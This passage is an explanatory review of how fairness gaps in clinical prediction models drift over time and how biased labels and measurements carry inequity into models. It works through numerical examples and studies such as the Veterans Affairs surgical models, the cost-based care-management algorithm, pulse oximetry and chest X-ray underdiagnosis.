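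The direction of a gap matters as well as its size. If a model's sensitivity for one group is 5 percentage points higher than for another at launch and 5 points lower three years later, the gap is the same size, but the first group has lost 10 points relative to the second. A gap can also shrink because results got worse for the group that had been doing better, without any improvement for the other group.

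To judge how an update affects the gap between patient groups, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, run the updated model and the unchanged original on the same patients in each period. They subtract the size of the original's gap from the size of the updated model's gap, then average the differences over all periods. A negative result means that the gap was smaller on average than it would have been without updating. The result can be negative even if the gap has grown since launch.

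### Three routes to fairness drift

The gap between patient groups can change when a dataset shift affects one group more than another. Suppose a new treatment reaches city hospitals several years before rural ones. A model trained before the treatment was introduced will predict too many deaths among city patients, while its predictions for rural patients will still be right.

Fairness can also drift because the mix of patients changes. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022) uses the term "demographic shift" for a change in how common each subgroup is, and warns that such a shift often invalidates the fairness guarantees of earlier methods. Most patient groups contain smaller groups, and a fixed model's performance for the whole group can change when their shares change. Suppose a model catches 70% of deteriorations in women under 65 and 50% in older women. If older women account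 for 20% of the deteriorations among women, the model's sensitivity for women is 66%. If their share rises to 60%, it falls to 58%. If the model catches 66% of deteriorations in men throughout, a gap of 8 percentage points develops between the sexes, even though the model's sensitivity for each age group of women has not changed.

A change in the mix of patients can greatly change a pooled figure. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began to use the model on a much broader population, and the number rose to 136, though it was only 22 among the original kind of patient.

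Third, gaps can change when an update helps one group more than another. A correction fitted to all patients at once mostly reflects the largest group, and new inputs can favour the patients who have them. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, added laboratory results to a model that lists the emergency patients most likely to need admission. The new list caught more of the admitted patients overall, but only 4.2% of those who had no laboratory results yet, compared with 18.8% when the team retrained the model with only its old inputs. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, also found that retraining on only the latest batch of patients widened the gaps between groups in small datasets on children and young people with diabetes.

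### When prevalence changes by different amounts

A disease can become more common in one group and less common in another, for example because pollution affects only part of a city. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) worked out how such a change affects the three main fairness criteria if the hospital does not update the model.

They assume a prior shift within each group. The prevalence P(*Y* | *A*), where *A* is the patient's group, may change, but P(*X* | *Y*, *A*), the distribution of features among the group's sick and well patients, must stay the same.

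If the features of sick patients and of well patients keep the same distributions within each group, a fixed model that satisfied equalized odds at launch will still satisfy it. The model gives the same score to the same features, so the same share of a group's sick patients will score above the threshold (the sensitivity), as will the same share of its well patients (the false positive rate). Any gap between groups in either rate therefore stays the same size, and each group's AUC is also unchanged.

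The other two criteria can fail because they also depend on the prevalence *p*. If *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate, the alert rate is *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), and PPV is *s* × *p* divided by the alert rate.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for patients in both the north and the south of a city, and 10% of patients in each area have the disease. At first, the model satisfies all three criteria. Prevalence then falls to 5% in the north and rises to 20% in the south. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients from each area.

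| | Either area, before | North, after | South, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| False alarms | 90 | 95 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Alert rate | 17% | 13.5% | 24% |
| PPV | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Nurses now answer more than two false alarms for each correct alert about a northern patient, but only one false alarm for every two correct alerts about a southern patient. The hospital would hardly notice this from overall accuracy, which falls only from 89% to 88.75%.

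The alert rate changes linearly with prevalence, by *s* − *f*, or 0.7 points, for each percentage point. PPV follows a curve that is steepest when the disease is rare. The fall in prevalence from 10% to 5% lowers PPV for northern patients by 17 points, while a fall from 45% to 40% would have lowered it by less than 3.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model can almost never satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift. The exception is when the two changes in prevalence balance. If *s* − *f* is the same in both groups, this means prevalence must rise or fall by the same number of points in each. They prove a similar result for predictive parity. The odds that an alert is correct equal *s*/*f* times the prevalence odds, so predictive parity holds before and after the shift only if the shift multiplies the prevalence odds by the same number in both groups. Here the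 shift multiplies them by 0.474 in the north and by 2.25 in the south.

### A correction that needs no new labels

Outcome labels often arrive late, and some hospitals may have to keep alert rates equal across patient groups in the meantime. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that uses old labelled records and, for current patients, only their features and group.

1. The hospital estimates the current prevalence in each group. One technique solves the alert-rate formula for *p*, which gives *p* = (alert rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). With alerts for 13.5% of northern patients, this is (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 5%. Another technique starts from a guess at the prevalence, corrects every prediction to match it, takes the average corrected prediction as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles.
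2. It corrects each patient's predicted risk with the odds method for a prior shift, using a separate multiplier for each group. Two patients whom the model gave a 30% risk would now have a risk of 17% if they came from the north and 49% if they came from the south.
3. It sets a separate threshold for each group. For every candidate alert rate, it finds the thresholds that produce that rate in all groups, and then keeps the rate with the fewest expected errors. The expected errors also follow from *s*, *f* and *p*, so this step needs no new labels either.

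In a simulation, prevalence rose from 30% to 50% in one group and fell from 50% to 30% in the other. Correcting the predictions and then setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in alert rates from 0.106 to 0.020, while accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%. But the equalized-odds gap, the sum of the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate, grew from 0.029 to 0.152, and the gap in positive predictive value grew from 0.144 to 0.229. The separate thresholds accounted for most of the reduction in the alert-rate gap, since using them without correcting the predictions reduced it to 0.023.

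The second step has a drawback even for a hospital that wants only accurate risks, not equal alert rates. If the hospital raises an alert at a corrected risk of 20%, a northern patient needs an original prediction of about 35% to trigger one, while a southern patient needs only 10%. Sensitivity therefore falls in the north and rises in the south. The COMPAS dispute involved the same choice between calibration and equal error rates.

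All of this assumes that sick and well patients in each group look the same as before, and there is evidence against that. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In one in three, sensitivity or specificity was associated with prevalence, and specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each extra point of prevalence. If that applied to the example, the false positive rate would rise from 10% to between 11% and 15% in the south and fall to between 7.5% and 9.5% in the north, so equalized odds would no longer hold exactly. These associations come from comparisons between studies, so they may overstate what happens when prevalence changes in one place.

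The mix of patients within a group can also make the assumption false. The same article describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate) was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. If high blood pressure became more common in one group, the test's error rates in that group would probably change. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) studied two medical applications and found cases where the actual shifts were more complex than researchers often assume.

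The theorem still provides a useful test. If a fixed model's sensitivity or specificity changes within a group by more than chance would explain, a change in prevalence cannot be the only cause.

### Ten years of surgery in the Veterans Affairs system

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed clinical evidence on fairness drift. The study covered 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. The researchers used data from 2013 to train random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The inputs followed those of a widely used surgical risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and did not include race or ethnicity. The researchers then tested the models every quarter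 from 2014 to 2023.

The team compared Black with white patients and women with men, using self-reported race and sex. Other racial groups were too small to analyse by quarter. For each outcome, the team used a single threshold for all patients, choosing the one with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity in the whole population. The thresholds were 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia.

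The team followed two versions of each model. They left one unchanged and monitored the other with a program that tracked calibration across all patients and signalled when it worsened. They then used a statistical test to choose the smallest adequate correction, based on recent cases. The options were to keep the model as it was, shift all its predictions up or down, stretch or compress them as well, or fit a more flexible curve. The corrections are all forms of recalibration, so the study provides little evidence about full retraining. Over the ten years, the procedure updated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

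Some gaps existed from the start. In the 2013 test data, accuracy was higher for women than for men by 12.5 points for death, 9.6 for readmission and 9.0 for pneumonia. But sensitivity was lower for women by 13.8 points for readmission and 17.9 points for pneumonia, so the models missed a larger share of the women who had these complications. Accuracy in predicting death and pneumonia was also slightly higher for Black patients than for white patients, by 2.0 and 1.3 points respectively. Davis and colleagues found no clear differences in AUC or calibration by race or sex.

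Over the following decade, accuracy and calibration got worse in all three unchanged models. The table shows how the main gaps changed. Calibration here is measured by the integrated calibration index, the average distance between predicted risk and observed frequency, where zero is ideal.

| Gap | Unchanged model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, by race | Held | Held |
| Pneumonia accuracy, by race | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved in both groups |
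| Calibration for all outcomes, by race | Mostly held | Mostly held |
| Readmission accuracy, by sex | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Death accuracy, by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia accuracy, by sex | Widened | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia calibration, by sex | Narrowed | Held, and was wider than in the unchanged model in later years |

The readmission model's performance declined the most overall, but its racial gaps were stable because the decline was about equal for Black and white patients. Updating the model restored its overall accuracy and calibration without changing those gaps. Updating also lowered its sensitivity, which had been rising, to below its 2013 level. Lowering every prediction has the same effect as raising the threshold, so it removes some correct alerts along with the false ones.

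For pneumonia, the model was at first slightly more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Accuracy then fell for both groups, but it fell faster for Black patients, until the model was less accurate for them than for white patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close this new gap.

The gaps in accuracy and specificity between women and men widened in all three unchanged models. Women already had the higher accuracy, so these gaps grew because the results for men worsened faster. The effect of updating on the pneumonia gap is uncertain. The statistical tests showed no significant effect (*p* = 0.73 to 0.75), but Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating reduced some of the widening.

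The pneumonia model is also the clearest case of two measures moving in opposite directions. Its accuracy gap between the sexes widened while its calibration gap narrowed. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating the model then improved calibration more for men than for women, which brought the gap back. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because the data included far more operations on men (1,580,989) than on women (158,677). Under a strict parity standard for calibration, the model became fairer when its predictions for men got worse, and updating it made it less fair.

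Differences in how prevalence changed cannot fully explain these results, because specificity drifted in all three models for both men and women. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, it would have stayed constant within each group. Patients also became sicker, which probably contributed to the drift. Kidney failure was present in 11.5% of cases in 2013 and 14.6% of later ones, and heart failure rose from 9.9% to 12.3%. Higher predicted risks put more patients above a fixed threshold, including many who go on to have no complication. Davis and colleagues measured the drift but did not trace its causes.

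### How firm the Veterans Affairs findings are

The results for women are based on few events. Women made up 7.6% of cases in 2013 and 11.5% in 2023. The 2013 test set was a fifth of that year's cases, so it included about 2,600 operations on women. Complications were rarer in women than in men, so these operations were probably followed by fewer than 30 deaths and fewer than 60 cases of pneumonia. The estimated gap in sensitivity for death was 8.6 points in women's favour, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 22.5 points against them to 21.5 points in their favour. Each later quarter had about 3,700 operations on women, with fewer than 40 deaths.

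Looking only at the size of a gap is risky with groups this small. If two groups have the same true sensitivity, their measured sensitivities will still differ by chance. The average size of that difference over many samples is above zero, because ignoring its direction stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out. Ceross and Zhu calculate that when a model's true rate is 50% in both groups, samples of 500 patients from one group and 2,000 from the other will show a gap of about 2 points on average. Comparing two models does not necessarily remove this error. In one of their examples, updating the model widened the true gap by 5 points, but the estimated increase averaged only about 3 points because chance inflated the original model's gap more than the updated model's.

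Some audits can even get the direction of change wrong. In another simulation, with 25 relevant patients in the smaller group in each period, updating widened the average gap by 2 points, but one statistical procedure showed a reduction in 136 of 2,000 audits. The Veterans Affairs team avoided inflating its gap estimates by keeping the sign of each difference, but no choice of measure can make up for too few events.

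Davis and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They judged trends partly by eye and partly with tests for a straight-line change, which can miss a gap that opens and closes again. They did not correct for the number of tests, although they used a stricter cut-off of *p* < 0.01. Nine measures, three outcomes, two comparisons and two versions of each model would make 108 tests, and about one would pass that cut-off by chance if no gap had changed. Several passed, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

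The study provides strong evidence that fairness gaps can change after a model is launched, and that updating the model for the whole population does not reliably control them. It provides weaker evidence about how often these gaps change elsewhere, because 91% of the operations were on men and all took place in one health system. It also measured only predictions, not their effects on patients.

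### Why a gap need not be unfair

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, object to inferring unfairness from unequal performance, as most such studies encourage readers to do. They show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups whose patients differ. A gap can therefore open over time while every prediction remains correct.

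Suppose a model predicts complications after surgery and gives every patient the correct risk, 40% for frail patients and 10% for everyone else. The hospital acts on risks of 20% or more, so all frail patients get an alert. At first, half the men and half the women are frail. Among 1,000 women, 200 of the 500 frail patients and 50 of the 500 others have a complication, so the alerts cover 200 of the 250 complications, or 80%. The figures for men are the same.

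The hospital then starts operating on many healthier women, and the frail share among women falls to 20%. Now 80 of 200 frail women and 80 of 800 other women have a complication. The model catches 80 of these 160 complications, a sensitivity of 50%. Sensitivity for men hasn't changed, so there is now a 30-point gap, even though frail women and other women still get the same correct prediction as before. Specificity for women has risen from 60% to 86%, and accuracy from 65% to 80%.

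Women in the Veterans Affairs data started in a similar position for readmission and pneumonia. The models had higher accuracy and specificity but lower sensitivity for women than for men, with no clear difference in AUC or calibration. Complications were also less common among women. Differences in the mix of patients could have produced this pattern without any fault in the models, but the study did not test this.

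The two invented examples also show that different shifts create gaps in different measures. PPV changed in the north and south of the city while sensitivity stayed the same, and the reverse happened in the surgical example, where PPV stayed at 40%. A hospital that tracks only one of these measures could see a large fairness drift or none, depending on what had changed among its patients.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether such a difference accounts for a gap. They weight the patients in the whole population so that it resembles the group on a chosen characteristic, then compare the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in the group. In the surgical example, the hospital would weight all its patients so that 20% were frail, as among the women. Sensitivity in the weighted population would be 50%, the same as for women, so frailty accounts for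 the whole gap.

The right characteristic to weight by depends on how the groups differ. Weighting by patients' features can explain a gap if the groups differ only in those features and patients with the same features have the same risk. Weighting by the outcome works if the groups differ only in prevalence and the model does not use group membership as an input. In the other cases that Pfohl and colleagues analyse, neither is enough. If a model is the best possible model for every group, weighting by its risk score will explain the gap. In their test on US census data, the features accounted for more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in predictions of income than of enrolment in public health insurance.

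The check can also make a bad model look fair. Suppose a model predicts poorly for frail patients because its training data included few of them, and frailty is more common among women. Weighting by frailty would make the gap between women and men disappear, but most of the errors would still affect women, and better training data might have prevented them. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their analysis mainly concerns models that already fit well, and real models often fit small groups badly.

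A widening gap between patient groups is a reason to investigate, starting with each group's own results. Updating the Veterans Affairs pneumonia model widened the calibration gap between the sexes compared with leaving the model alone, but it did so because predictions improved for men. Withholding the update to keep the gap small would have been a mistake. The racial gap in accuracy among surgical patients is more worrying, because accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients and stayed unequal after the updates. A weighted comparison could show how much of the difference came from changes in which patients had surgery.

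Even a gap that has been explained may need action. The difference in prevalence accounts for the entire gap in PPV between the north and the south of the city, but seven in ten alerts about northern patients are still false, and nurses may start to ignore them. The difference in prevalence may itself result from an injustice, such as a polluting factory in a poor district. Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness depends on how decisions based on the model affect people's outcomes, which performance figures alone cannot establish.

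These comparisons are also unreliable when the data misrepresent the patients. If doctors miss pneumonia more often in women than in men, a model could match the records equally closely for both sexes and still underestimate women's risk. Weighting the same records would not reveal the error. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when bias affects which patients enter the data, both the raw and weighted comparisons may be invalid unless researchers know or assume how the bias arose.

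## How biased labels and measurements carry inequity into a model

A model can match its records perfectly and still treat patients unequally if the records are wrong about who is ill. Perpetuation means that a model reproduces an inequity already present in its training data. This can happen without drift, even when patients, treatments and record-keeping have not changed since training and the model predicts its label equally well in every group.

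Suppose a health plan offers extra nursing to patients whose predicted costs for the next year reach $8,000. Patients in group A cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness. Patients in group B have more trouble getting appointments, so they cost $1,500 a year for each illness. If a model predicts these costs correctly, the plan will offer nursing to patients in group A who have four illnesses, but patients in group B will need six to qualify. Retraining the model on newer data won't change this as long as the difference in access lasts, and testing its predictions against recorded costs will show no error.

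Inequity can enter a model from four sources, which differ in how easily a developer can detect them.

| Source | Example | Visible in a test against the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy label | Cost stands in for need | No, the test needs another measure of need |
| Underdiagnosis in the records | Doctors miss a disease more often in women | No, someone has to re-examine the patients or images |
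| Unequal measurement error | A device reads too high in patients with dark skin | Partly, if the label does not depend on the device |
| Too few examples | The group makes up 2% of the training data | Yes, if the test data include enough of the group |

### The care-management algorithm

The best-known case of a proxy label comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex needs more attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

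The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

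The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia were also worse at equal scores.

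This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but they could not separate these with their data.

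The enrolment cutoff turned this difference into unequal access. To estimate the effect, the team simulated a fairer selection. They replaced a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably raise the share much less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance, and only replaced white patients with Black ones.

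The team then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
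| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding those with high costs.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the problem. However, the analysis covers only predictions, and the paper does not report whether the new label changed who enrolled or how they fared.

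### Later work on the choice of label

In 2020 the US Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, which describes the agency's request for public comment, cites the care-management case and race terms in clinical formulas.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also returns to this case, examining which inputs a model should use when its label is a proxy. Adding an input can do harm, although developers usually assume that more inputs give better predictions. The harm can occur when, among otherwise similar patients, the input is associated with higher need but a lower proxy value, or the reverse. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker but cost less because they visit less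 often. Adding distance to the model would improve its cost predictions but lower the scores of people who need more help.

Developers may be able to detect a biased label before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a tool called AEquity on the same three candidate labels. The tool measures how readily a model learns each label in each group. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, only 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. AEquity can only compare recorded labels, so it could not have helped a health plan that had only cost data.

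### Pulse oximeters

Inequity can also enter a model through its inputs. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses the light that passes through it to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the device can read too high in people with dark skin.

Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan, when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that usually reassures staff, the blood test showed a true saturation below 88% in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. In data from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used recorded race as a stand-in for skin colour, which varies widely within each group.

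This error can carry into a model that predicts deterioration. Suppose that among patients with a reading of 94%, 30% of those with a true saturation below 88% deteriorate, and 10% of the others do. If the Michigan percentages apply to these patients, the average risk at this reading is 12.3% for Black patients and 10.7% for white patients. If 15% of the training patients are Black and the model does not use race, it will learn a risk of 11.0% for both groups.

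That error is small only on average. Of every 1,000 Black patients with this reading, 117 have a 30% risk but get a prediction of 11%, as do 36 of every 1,000 white patients. If the alert threshold is 20%, none of them triggers an alert unless another input, such as breathing rate, reveals the problem. Adding race as an input would raise the prediction for Black patients to 12.3%, which is correct on average, but only a better measurement can identify the 117 at higher risk.

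The oximeter can distort the label too. The label for eCARTv5, the ward model, included transfers to intensive care, and doctors consider oxygen readings when deciding on one. Suppose staff recognise and record only half of the deteriorations among patients whose low oxygen the oximeter has hidden. The recorded risks would be 10.6% for Black patients and 10.2% for white patients. Three-quarters of the true difference would be missing from the data, and a test of calibration by race would show almost no problem. Death is a safer label in this respect because staff record it regardless of the oximeter reading.

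Measurement error can vary with frailty as well as race. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and the estimate is less reliable in frail people who have little muscle. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) suggest this as a possible reason their model predicted kidney transplant failure less well in older patients.

### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

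Models that read medical images usually learn from diagnoses that clinicians have already made. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston and Stanford and from the US National Institutes of Health. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of images showing a recorded disease that were labelled "no finding" by the model. If a hospital's software wrongly labels a patient healthy, that patient may wait longer to see a doctor.

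In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. The same groups had fewer false reports of disease, so the models were more likely to label them healthy, not simply less accurate for them. In the NIH data, underdiagnosis was instead higher for men and patients over 80, though the figure for the oldest patients came from very few images.

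Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups, for example Black patients with chronic lung disease. They argue that the models repeat the doctors' missed diagnoses and add more, which would make the outputs more unequal than the data. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) explain in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that the experiment could measure only the added errors, because Seyyed-Kalantari's team had split each collection at random and the test labels therefore contained the same bias as the training labels.

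Suppose, as before, that doctors miss pneumonia more often in women than in men, and recorded 180 of 200 cases in men and 140 of 200 in women. A model that reproduces these records exactly will have a sensitivity of 100% in both sexes when developers test it on them, but its true sensitivity is 90% for men and 70% for women. A larger dataset with the same bias would not reveal the missed cases. To find them, researchers need labels from a separate source, such as a panel of radiologists who reread the images.

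The gaps that do appear in these tests can have several causes. Bernhardt and colleagues distinguish between differences in patient mix, in prevalence and in how clinicians label the images. Like Pfohl and colleagues, they think that telling these causes apart requires outside knowledge of how the bias arose.

### Imaging studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still find gaps in imaging models. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) measured them with the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity. The gap was 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. A group can have a low AUPRC just because the disease is rare in that group, since random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence.

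The largest of the new studies, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public image-analysis networks. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model showed a significant racial difference in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks images with the disease above those without it. But the false positive rate, which depends on the decision threshold, differed significantly by race in 107 of the 117 models in Boston, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the disease. At Stanford it differed in 54 models, with a median gap of 6.

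Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed diagnoses. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically detected disease in 50 of 100 affected images from Hispanic patients and 70 of 100 from white patients. They raised false alarms in 13 of 100 unaffected images from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from white patients. The models generally gave Hispanic patients lower scores, so a smaller share of their images reached the threshold used for all patients.

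This suggests that a hospital could reduce such a gap by adjusting thresholds without retraining the model, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected to separate thresholds because the right threshold is hard to estimate for a small group, self-reported race has unclear boundaries, and the software would need to know each patient's group.

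In Boston, the typical racial difference in AUC was 0.060, but the test could typically detect only differences above 0.082, so the study may have missed real differences in ranking. It also could not detect whether models perpetuated underdiagnosis, because the labels came from the hospitals' own records.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tried to reduce the gaps by limiting the demographic information a model can use. Imaging networks encode a patient's age, sex and race even when they aren't trained to. The researchers removed the part of this information that a simple linear model could recover, then retrained the diagnostic layer. In one network, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 went from 16.7 points above that of the largest age group to 5.4 points above it. In another, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. AUC dropped by 0.01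 to 0.02. The racial gaps also shrank, but the change in the first network could have been due to chance, and the change in the second was very small. The models' use of age therefore accounts for part of the age gap, but there is little evidence yet that the same method works for race.

### Too few examples of a group

A model best fits the patients who are most common in its training data. Suppose a laboratory result means a 10% risk in group A and a 30% risk in group B, and group B makes up 5% of the training data. A model with no input that distinguishes the groups will learn a risk of 11%, which is nearly right for group A and far too low for group B. Collecting more patients from group B would not be enough to solve this, because even with equal numbers from each group, the model would learn 20%, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. The model also needs an input that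 explains why the risks differ.

The size of a group is often a poor predictor of how well a model works for it. Roller and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care with data from the Boston hospital. The AUPRC was 0.62 for white patients, who made up 71% of the data, and 0.45 for Black patients, who made up 9%. But it was 0.56 for Asian patients and 0.77 for Hispanic patients, who made up only 2% and 3%. The last two figures are unreliable because those groups are small, and the only difference by race that the team found statistically significant was between white and Black patients. Part of that difference probably reflects the lower death rate among Black patients, which was 9% compared with 13% overall. Their AUC was also lower, at 0.86 compared with 0.89.

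Lotfinia and colleagues tested balance more directly by pretraining some of their networks on equal numbers of images from each racial group. The median racial gap in false positive rates within hospitals was 9.6 points with balanced pretraining, no better than the 8.9 points with the natural mix. They balanced only the pretraining data, and the classifiers that made the final predictions still learned from the natural mix of patients. The result shows that balanced pretraining is not sufficient, but it provides little evidence about whether more examples would help at the final stage.

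### The argument that a model only reflects reality

A developer might defend a model such as the care-management algorithm with the following argument.

1. The model predicts the recorded outcome equally well in every group.
2. The recorded outcome is a fact. Black patients really did cost less.
3. A prediction that matches the facts adds no unfairness of its own.
4. So the unfairness lies in society or the health system, and the model is not at fault.

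The first premise was roughly true of the care-management algorithm but is false of many imaging models, whose error rates differ between groups even in tests on the developers' own records.

The second premise is true of costs, but the hospital used the score to find patients who needed help, and the score was wrong as a measure of need. The premise is even weaker for missed diagnoses, because a patient with no pneumonia on record may still have had it.

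Developers must choose which label a model predicts, because the facts about patients do not determine that choice. Total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions are all facts about the same patients, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% depending on which one the model predicted. A model can also pass a fairness test and still preserve a bias that is already in the outcome. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that neither calibration nor equalized odds rules this out.

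Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable label for a programme meant to save money, but total cost was a worse label than avoidable cost even for that purpose. Care management mainly works by preventing emergencies and hospital stays. The model trained on the costs of these events captured 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total costs, and also selected more Black patients.

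The argument is partly right, because a better label does not remove the barriers that keep Black patients' spending low. An accurate prediction of an unjust outcome can also be useful. If poor patients die more often after surgery, a hospital can use a model that predicts this correctly to direct more follow-up care to them, but it could also use the same prediction to refuse them operations.

### Whether a corrected model is fairer than clinicians

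A better defence is that models should be compared with clinicians, who have biases of their own. Researchers can test a model on thousands of patients, find a flaw and change the label, which is much easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors.

The care-management study offers some support. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions after seeing the scores, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%, so a model with a better label would have corrected far more of the bias than the doctors did. The comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgment, however, because the algorithm had already influenced which patients they considered and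 administrative rules limited who could enrol.

Evidence from knee X-rays is more direct. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade (*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*). The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful disease that the grading system missed, and a network trained to copy the grades would have missed them too.

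The evidence against the claim comes from CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the model with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford, using a separate set of expert labels as the standard. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, but its gaps in missed diagnoses by sex, age and race were larger than theirs for the three conditions the team examined most closely.

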